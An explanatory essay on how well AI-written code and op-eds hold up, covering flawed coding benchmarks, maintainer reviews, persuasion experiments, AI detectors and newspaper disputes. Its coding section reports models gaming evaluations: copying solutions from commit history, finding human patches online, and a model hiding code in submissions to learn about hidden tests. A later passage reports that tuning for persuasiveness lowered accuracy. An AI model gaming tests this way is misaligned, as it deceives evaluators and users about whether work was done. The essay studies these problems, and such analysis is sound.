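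In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks that developers use to train models. They counted an error only if they could demonstrate it by running code. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Of the patches from a small model that passed the tests, 26% were wrong, and Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether another 37% were correct. Stronger models may produce fewer wrong patches that pass.

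The tasks that looked hardest were the most likely to have unfair tests. In a sample of the collection, 74% of the tasks that the small model never solved had an unfair test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one sentence to the description raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight. The last few unsolved problems on a benchmark are therefore poor evidence of what models can't do.

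Without a benchmark's hidden tests, a user often has only the tests that the model wrote or chose. An agent's report that all of these pass is weak evidence that the code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing the agent's own tests raised the odds that the code would pass the hidden tests by a factor of only about 1.1.

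Choosing better tests helps somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a different model, Qwen3.6-27B. When the model ran only its own script and the script passed, the patch passed the hidden tests 60% of the time. When it ran the test file that the hidden tests belong to, the figure was 72%.

### What the tests leave out

A patch that does exactly what the issue asks may still be unwelcome because it is hard to read, slow or insecure, or because it breaks something else. On open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, programmers called maintainers decide which patches to merge into the software.

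METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

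After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others for breaking other code or not solving the problem at all. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

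The models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Later models may do better. But the test resembles how a non-expert is likely to use a model. She can't give the kind of feedback a maintainer would, so she gets the first version or something close to it.

The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 issues, which seems to conflict with the audits. The sample is small and covers three of the twelve projects. A maintainer can also turn down a patch for its style even if it should have passed the tests, so the maintainers' reviews and the audits measure different things.

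METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) examined how much work remains after the tests pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that such patches would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours.

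Both studies used mature projects with strict standards. The complaints about documentation and formatting matter when other people will have to understand and change a program, but someone who wants a script to rename her holiday photos can ignore most of them. Code is most like an op-ed in its readability, which no test measures and competent people disagree about. That disagreement may partly explain why the maintainers turned down a third of the human patches.

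Code can give correct answers too slowly, as some of Claude Opus 4's contest programs did. Tests can measure speed, but many don't. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Of the 30 patches it measured, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the patch did anything.

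Tests of security repairs have a similar weakness. The obvious test is to repeat the attack, but a patch can pass by disabling the feature that was attacked. *CodeMechanic* (2026) presents a system that wrote 51 patches that passed this test, but manual inspection showed that 17 of them broke something the program was supposed to do. *PatchBench* (2026) also checks that a repaired program still gives the right output on harmless input. Without that check, the success rates of the agents it tested would have been 4.7 to 11.3 points higher. These results don't show how often models introduce new vulnerabilities into ordinary code, where there is no known attack to repeat.

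### Passing the tests without doing the task

In the failures described so far, the model attempted the task but made a mistake the tests missed. A model can also write a program designed only to pass the tests. For the largest-sum problem, the program could store the six test lists with their answers and return 0 for any other list. It would pass all six tests without adding anything up.

Hiding the tests prevents this only if the model can't find them or the official solution. Some models given SWE-bench Pro tasks copied solutions from the project's commit history, which records all earlier and later changes to the code. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the human programmer's patch online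 several times, and METR excluded those runs.

The way developers train coding models is a reason to worry that the models' code may pass its tests without working. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that passed the tests more likely in future. This rewards a program that exploits a loophole in the tests as much as one that works.

It is less clear how much harm comes from training models on flawed tests. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of the unfair tests from a small model's training tasks, its scores on two other benchmarks rose by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrongly accepted patches made no detectable difference. But the other three quarters still earned a reward, and the benchmarks used for the final scores may accept the same kinds of wrong patches. The experiment therefore can't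 rule out that training on weak tests teaches models bad habits.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some runs, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

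METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The results differ so much because METR has few very long tasks, and the horizon depends on where the model begins to fail them. If the cheating runs count as successes, the model fails so rarely that its fitted success rate falls to 50% only at lengths far beyond the longest task. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 50% point could be almost anywhere.

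METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

For someone who needs the work done, the usual rule makes the most sense, because a task that the model cheated on is still undone. The resulting score may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It could also overstate it if METR missed some of the cheating. METR could see the model's unedited reasoning, which most users can't.

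## Do model-written arguments persuade as well as those of human experts?

Researchers can measure whether an op-ed changes readers' minds, though they can't run it against hidden tests as they can with code. They have scored how persuasive arguments are in experiments with thousands of people, and these scores can be used to compare models with human writers, much as contest scores are for code.

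### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants rate their support for a policy, such as a cap on rents, from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). The researchers then randomly assign each participant to read either an argument for the policy or a control text on an unrelated topic, and ask for the rating again. The argument's effect is the average change in rating among those who read it, minus the average change among those who read the control text. If the average rating rises from 48 to 53 in the argument group and from 48 to 49 in the control group, the effect is 4 points.

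Because the assignment is random, only chance can make one group more left-wing or better educated than the other. The control text accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because people think harder about a question the second time they see it. An average shift of 4 points doesn't show how many people changed sides, since every reader may have moved by 4 points, or one in ten may have moved by 40 and the rest not at all.

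People can think better of a message without changing their opinion, as Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. So asking people how convincing they found a text, though simpler, doesn't measure whether it changed their opinion.

### What a newspaper op-ed achieves

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five op-eds that had appeared in outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. All argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat tax. In the first experiment, 3,571 people recruited online each read one of the op-eds or none. A second experiment repeated this with four of the op-eds and 2,181 journalists, legislative staff, academics and other professionals.

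Among the online readers, the effects ranged from 0.43 to 0.92 on a 7-point scale. The scale has six steps, so this is roughly 7 to 15 points out of 100, with an average of about 11. The average for the professionals was about 7. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and almost as much remained after thirty. The op-eds persuaded both Republicans and Democrats, though Democrats somewhat less.

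These estimates probably overstate the effect on ordinary newspaper readers, who skip articles that bore them or that they expect to disagree with. Coppock and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be an upper bound. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants. Two of the three researchers worked there, and its scholars wrote four of the five op-eds, but it had agreed to publication regardless of the results.

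The study is a useful baseline for how well professional opinion writing persuades, but it is rough because it included no model-written articles and later experiments used other topics and shorter texts.

### Short messages by older models

Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Compared with a neutral text, model-written arguments for a public smoking ban raised support by 3.6 points, and arguments by ordinary people raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the model's arguments raised support by 1.8 points and the human ones by about 2.4. The difference between model and human arguments was not statistically significant for either policy. In the third experiment, which had no human writers, model-written arguments for four other policies had an average effect of about 3 points.

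In the first two experiments, a participant also picked one of five model-written messages for other people to read, much as a user without expertise might. The chosen messages did 0.9 points better than unselected ones, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 1.9. Choosing among drafts may therefore help a little, but it may not help at all.

In the second experiment, about 94% of people who read a model's message thought a person had written it. Compared with readers of the human messages, they rated the author of their message as better informed, more logical and less angry, but less unique.

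*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) tested GPT-4 against human persuasion experts, a higher bar than ordinary people, with 4,955 participants and issues that divide Americans. GPT-4 rivalled the experts overall and beat them on some issues. Instructing it to write as a partisan of one of the parties made no significant difference. A review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), reports that GPT-4's messages shifted opinions by around 4 to 6 points and ranks them above those of professional political consultants. Another review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes GPT-4 and the consultants as about equally persuasive.

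Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether people discount an argument when told that AI wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved views by 9.74 points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect, although more than nine in ten of the participants who saw a label believed it.

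Everyone in this experiment read a persuasive message, so the experiment is better evidence about labels than about how much the messages persuaded people. The 9.74 points may also be partly due to the topics, since few people have firm views on paying student athletes. The evidence on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites a study in which labelling an argument as AI-generated could make it less persuasive.

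All of these models are now old. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Gallegos and colleagues released the first version of their paper in April 2025. Newer models may write more persuasive messages, but greater size alone probably wouldn't help much. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) compared 720 short messages by 24 models of different sizes and found that persuasiveness grew with the logarithm of size, which means that each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of persuasiveness.

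### Pooling the older studies

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Any general advantage for either side in these studies was tiny compared with the effect of the op-eds that Coppock and colleagues tested, which moved online readers by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, according to the *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*.

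The results varied around the average more than chance would explain, which is unsurprising because the studies covered subjects as different as vaccination, propaganda and quiz questions. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model they included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes that model in one of the largest comparisons. In an experiment on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, 5,267 people encountered a chatbot, human persuasion or a placebo. Human persuasion had a slightly larger effect than the chatbot across the three issues combined. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang (2023) also found early AI systems no more persuasive than people on average, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in the 2026 study described next.

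### Chatbots against debating champions

Newer models have done much better in live conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The researchers told six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade participants by providing information.

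The human persuaders were much stronger than in earlier studies. They included the best 87 of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The top prize was £1,000, and the debaters' pay for each conversation also rose with how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

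| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching. Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, which consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect then rose by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

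The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked to the AI gave 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more.

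These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recontacted participants in the first three experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

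### Why the chatbots won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote about 280.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether length and speed mattered by limiting some of the AIs to replies of human length at human speed. With these limits, the AIs' advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

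Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is only a correlation between averages, and the limits changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims, so it is not certain that the claims themselves persuaded people. A long, instant reply may also leave people less time to think of objections. Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, including among the human persuaders.

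Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) don't know why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

### What carries over to a printed op-ed

Models roughly tied with people in the experiments with short messages, which are closer to op-eds than the conversations are, even though the messages were shorter than most op-eds. The models' large leads in the table come from chat, and the mechanism behind them is mostly absent in print. The debaters had to compose each reply on the spot and couldn't paste in prepared text, while a human op-ed writer can spend a week choosing facts and gets the same number of words as a model.

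When held to human limits on length and speed, the AI only tied with coached debating champions. This was the closest these experiments came to an equal contest. The tie is impressive, but it doesn't show how the same model would do against an economist who has written a column for twenty years, or how much either would gain from more time.

Chatbots can also answer a person's objections, which an op-ed can't, but it isn't clear how much this helps. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between one-off messages and conversations when they considered only format. When they also accounted for the model and the subject, they found that models did considerably worse relative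 to people in one-off messages than in conversations, but they warn that 12 data points are too few to trust that analysis.

A reasonable guess is that an op-ed by a current model persuades about as well as one by a competent professional. None of the evidence here shows that it would persuade much better.

### Persuasion and accuracy

If a chatbot is more persuasive when it makes more claims, its developer can increase its persuasiveness by getting it to make more, some of which may be false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this in three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy.

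Post-training (further training of a model that has already learned to write) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the model's instructions raised it by up to 27%. These increases are relative, so a 51% increase would turn an effect of 8 points into about 12. Both methods are likely to matter more than tailoring arguments to the individual or using larger models. Where they made models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate.

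In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, which suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. More likely, a model pushed to supply more facts uses weaker ones once it has run out of good ones. Accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less. A model can be both persuasive and accurate, but its persuasiveness isn't evidence of its accuracy.

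The people in those conversations were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. An automated system checked the claims, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation, so people may be somewhat better at spotting inaccuracy than 0.05 suggests, but they would have to be much better for their judgment to be useful.

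If true and false claims persuade equally well, a reader who accepts whatever persuades her is as likely to accept a false claim as a true one. Her judgment then adds nothing, because a equals b in the formula for an imperfect check.

### Persuasiveness as a measure of quality

Suppose a model writes one op-ed for repealing a rent cap and another for keeping it, and each shifts its readers' views by 5 points in the intended direction. The two op-eds score equally well on persuasion, but they can't both be right about whether the cap should stay. Two programs that gave opposite answers to the same coding problem couldn't both pass a hidden test.

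The same is true of op-eds by people. One of the five that Coppock and colleagues tested defended scientists who doubt what its author called alarmist claims about the climate. It made readers less inclined to describe climate change as a crisis. The size of that shift shows how much the article affected readers, but not whether it was right about the climate.

Persuasion shows that readers understood the argument well enough to respond to it, and perhaps that they learned something. Half of the effect that Coppock and colleagues measured lasted a month, and they infer from this that the op-eds gave readers new information. An article that changes nobody's mind may be unclear or may contain nothing its readers hadn't already considered. Persuasiveness may be most of what matters to a campaign that only wants votes, but an editor also cares whether the facts are right and the prose is good,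 which these experiments don't measure.

Even a writer who only wants to persuade can rarely measure how persuasive a particular draft is. Bai and colleagues compared human and model-written messages about assault weapons using about 1,500 readers, and could estimate the difference only to within 1.2 points either way. That margin is large next to the 1.8-point effect of the model's messages. A writer can ask a dozen friends which of two drafts they prefer, but that is too few people to show which draft would change more minds.

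## Are model-written op-eds accurate and well written?

An op-ed can change readers' minds and still get its facts wrong. An opinion editor wants true facts, an argument that follows from them, something readers haven't heard before, and an author who believes what she signs. Good prose helps too. Researchers have measured some of these qualities, but mostly in other kinds of writing. They have counted factual errors in news articles and asked people to judge the prose of short literary texts. They have also used software to estimate how many op-eds contain model-written text. None of these studies tested whether an op-ed's argument was sound or new.

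### How many op-eds contain model-written text

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check two large collections of articles. Pangram splits an article into segments and estimates the probability that AI wrote each one. It then labels the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed, where "mixed" means that some segments look human-written and others look AI-generated.

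One collection held 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled about 5% of them AI-generated and another 4% mixed. The other collection held 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, going back to August 2022.

At those three papers, Pangram flagged 4.56% of the opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 0.71% of the news articles. Opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged overall, ten times as likely at the *Post* and less than twice as likely at the *Times*. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram flagged fewer than 0.5% of the pieces by veteran columnists.

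Of the flagged opinion pieces, 86.5% were labeled "mixed," which can mean anything from a model polishing two paragraphs the author had already written to a model writing half the piece from scratch.

AI use has probably grown since. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* examined 310 guest pieces from three leading publications over about a month in the summer of 2026. Pangram rated 10 of them at least 80% AI and found some AI text in another 40, for a total of 16%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.56%, which included staff columnists.

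The share was higher among local politicians. The news outlet New York Focus ran 54 op-eds by elected officials in New York through Pangram, which flagged 28, according to PJ Media's *AI Can Write the Manual. Should It Write the Column?* (2026). Nine politicians acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, and four denied it. Five others couldn't say whether anyone had used AI on the op-eds published under their names, so they had probably left much of the writing to someone else.

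### How often the detector is wrong

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so almost any AI label on an older article is a false alarm. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. If it wrongly flagged the same share of all pieces published in the summer of 2025, only three or four of the roughly 156 it flagged would be false alarms.

Where AI text is rarer, the same false-positive rate makes a larger share of flags false. If that rate also holds for news articles at the three papers, about one in seven flags on those articles is false. Removing the false positives from both groups would widen the gap between opinion and news from 6.4-fold to about sevenfold, so detector error doesn't explain the gap.

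These estimates assume that human writing has not changed since 2022. People who read a lot of model-written prose may have started to write like it, which would raise the false alarm rate. Some of Russell's co-authors work for Pangram's maker, though the test on old articles has no obvious flaw.

We know less about how much AI text Pangram misses, or what exactly it counts as AI text. Russell and colleagues gave a rival detector, GPTZero, 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and GPTZero classed 108 of them as human. The researchers suggest that the two programs treat partly human text differently. Other detectors are worse. Futurism warns that many, especially free ones, are notoriously unreliable, and mentions a widely shared screenshot of one that rated a passage from *Frankenstein* as entirely AI-generated.

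### Errors in AI-labelled news

Russell and colleagues checked 200 news articles by hand for false or invented claims, which are called hallucinations when a model presents them as fact. They found at least one such claim in 41 of the 100 articles labelled AI-generated and in 5 of the 100 labelled human-written. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be 32% to 51% for the AI-labelled articles and 2% to 11% for the human-labelled ones, but chance can't account for the gap.

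The errors included invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. In a report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations did not match the transcript, although many were close to something a speaker had said. An *Advocate-Messenger* article about the paper's own history stated that it prints five days a week, but it prints only two.

There are several reasons not to apply the 41% to op-eds:

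- The reviewed articles were news, which contains more quotations and reported events than opinion writing does.
- Pangram had labelled them wholly AI-generated, while most flagged op-eds were mixed. A human author who wrote part of a piece may also have checked the rest, though this is far from certain.
- AI-labelled articles came disproportionately from small local papers. These may have fewer editors and make more mistakes whoever writes the articles, so some of the gap may be due to the papers.
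- The articles date from 2025, and newer models may invent less.

If the reviewers knew which articles Pangram had labelled AI-generated, they may also have searched those more thoroughly. But that bias would have to be very strong to turn 5 into 41.

Many articles can contain an error even when few of their claims are false. If each article makes 20 factual claims and the errors are independent, 41% of articles will contain an error when about 2.6% of claims are false. The figure for human-written articles corresponds to about 0.26% of claims being false. A reader who looked up two or three claims in an AI-written article would usually find them correct, even if the article contained an error elsewhere.

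Editors can miss errors in AI-written articles too. In February 2026 the *Baltimore Sun* published two news analyses that AI had written and its staff had reviewed. The publisher later said the staff should have caught an error, according to WYPR's *Newswriter unions slam Baltimore Sun's trial use of AI in news analysis* (2026).

### What trained writers and other readers prefer

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares the quality of literary prose by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with that of 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Kazuo Ishiguro.

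Writers and models received the same prompt, which contained twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment with the trained writers, and adds that they earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. Each training example paired a passage with its summary, so the model learned to turn a summary into that author's prose. They left out the passage the model would later have to recreate.

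The 28 writers then judged the excerpts, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated readers recruited online. In each pairwise comparison, a judge saw two excerpts written for the same task and picked which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The judges weren't told which excerpt came from a model.

In the results below, an odds ratio above 1 favours the model. Kappa measures how much judges agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

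| Question | Model | Judges | Odds ratio | AI excerpt chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompted | Trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Quality | Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Style | Prompted | Trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
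| Style | Prompted | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Style | Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Style | Fine-tuned | General readers | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The percentages are calculated from the odds ratios and are easier to interpret. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, those odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 7, so the ratio is 5.4. For prompted text, the trained writers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe these writers' ratios as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing.

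That is still a clear preference, but general readers did not share it. They leaned towards the prompted models on quality and were evenly split on style. One general reader's choice also barely predicted another's.

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference in favour of the AI excerpts. The reversal was large for style but modest for quality, where they chose the AI excerpt about 52% to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval). General readers favoured the fine-tuned model more strongly than the trained writers did on both style and quality.

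The judges also had to explain their choices, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the trained writers' reasons with those of 131 general readers. The general readers often praised an excerpt because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Trained writers more often pointed to a particular image, the narrator's point of view, or a sentence that explained too much.

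A guest contributor who asks a chatbot for an op-ed is doing roughly what the researchers did when they only prompted the models. If the fiction results carry over, professional writers would often find the op-ed worse than a good writer's work, and most readers wouldn't mind. The comparison is loose, though, because being easy to follow matters more in an op-ed than in literary fiction, and general readers may be the better judges of op-eds. The models also date from 2024, and current ones may write better when prompted.

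Fine-tuning is less relevant to occasional contributors, who have no large body of work to train a model on. A columnist with twenty years of articles could try it. It cost a median of $81 per author, and authors with more text to train on did not get noticeably better results. It would help the model sound like the columnist but would not make its figures for housing supply more accurate. The literary excerpts the judges read contained almost no factual claims that could be wrong.

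### The op-ed disputes of 2026

On 24 August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US Treasury's plan to buy back long-term bonds. Readers suspected he had used AI, the AI detector Pangram rated the article 100% AI, and Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used it. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that he denied AI had written all of it and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. He compared using AI for writing to using a calculator for maths.

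Opinions of the prose differed much as they had in the experiment. The Korean news agency Newspim reported Druckenmiller's joke that he was embarrassed only by how many people had told him the article was much better written than his usual work. Hensher (2026), in *Stanley Druckenmiller’s AI use signals a bleak future for writing*, picked out stock phrases such as "There is a quieter cost, too." Another line in Druckenmiller's article was that a high interest rate on government debt "isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." The line is memorable, but readers still have to work out whether the rate would do any harm.

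Paul Gigot, who runs the *Journal*'s opinion pages, defended the article. He asks whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. He said that nobody could doubt this was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

Other newspapers have been stricter. Earlier that month the *Financial Times*, whose rules forbid AI in the writing process, added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, who had used AI to condense a longer draft. The *Sydney Morning Herald* removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it, Tobitt reports.

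After the Druckenmiller column, the journalism site Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would do as the *Journal* had done. None of those who replied would. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises the answers. Its publisher says AI drafted the article and editors revised it. The *Los Angeles Times* lets outside contributors use AI for research but not for the text. *USA Today* allows only basic spelling and grammar checks.

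These rules are hard to enforce. An editor at the *Denver Post*, which screens submissions with a detector, is certain that the paper has published AI-written material without knowing it. Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* has tried detectors and doesn't find them especially reliable.

### Is AI authorship a fault?

Critics of the *Journal* argue that readers of an opinion page want more than the author's conclusion. Matthew Fleischer, the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s editorial page editor, said readers pay for "the words and thoughts of human beings", PJ Media reports. Dossier's *The Wall Street Slop Journal* objects to the calculator analogy because a calculator returns the result the user would have reached by hand, while a model can supply the argument itself. On this view, an author who puts her name on a model's argument takes credit for thinking she hasn't done.

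Readers also take a signed article as evidence that someone who knows the subject thought each sentence was true. That evidence is weaker if the author only skimmed a finished draft before sending it in. Readers usually can't allow for this because they aren't told. In a sample of 200 flagged news articles, Russell and colleagues found only seven whose authors disclosed any use of AI.

Defenders can answer that busy and powerful people often had someone else write their op-eds long before language models existed. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, quotes this comparison with ghostwriting, though he wants newspapers to demand original writing or full disclosure of who wrote it. Jung points out that newspapers already print articles that communications staff write or heavily edit for executives and officials, so it would be hard to fairly forbid ordinary contributors from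 polishing their prose with AI. She still objects to letting AI produce the argument or the draft.

The comparison with ghostwriters is fair on authorship but weaker on accuracy, because an editor can ask a ghostwriter where a figure came from, and a ghostwriter who invents quotations risks losing the job. How much this matters depends on how well the person who signs the op-ed knows the subject. Druckenmiller says he has talked about his subject for more than 15 years, so he could probably have spotted a serious error about bonds in a draft. Someone who doesn't know the subject can't do that, even if she sincerely agrees with the op-ed's conclusion.

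AI authorship is a good reason to ask who checked the article and to want that disclosed, but it isn't a flaw in the argument. A true claim about rent caps is still true if a model wrote it, just as a working program still works.

### What a detector's verdict is worth

A detector looks for wording that is more common in model-written text than in human text. It doesn't check facts or follow the argument, so its score is evidence only of where the wording came from, and that evidence is limited. Someone could give a model a detailed argument, reject several drafts and still end up with sentences that all look like AI. The 100% rating of Druckenmiller's article therefore doesn't establish Dossier's claim that no human touched it, which Druckenmiller disputes. Pangram rated Hausmann's column 79% AI, although according to the *Financial Times* he had used AI only to shorten a draft.

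AI-detection scores are also an unreliable guide to the quality of prose. Among literary excerpts by people and prompted models, trained writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram more confidently rated as AI, and clichés explained part of this. General readers did not share this tendency. Pangram detected 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, which the trained writers preferred to human work. A text with a low score can therefore be the work of a person or of a model that writes well.

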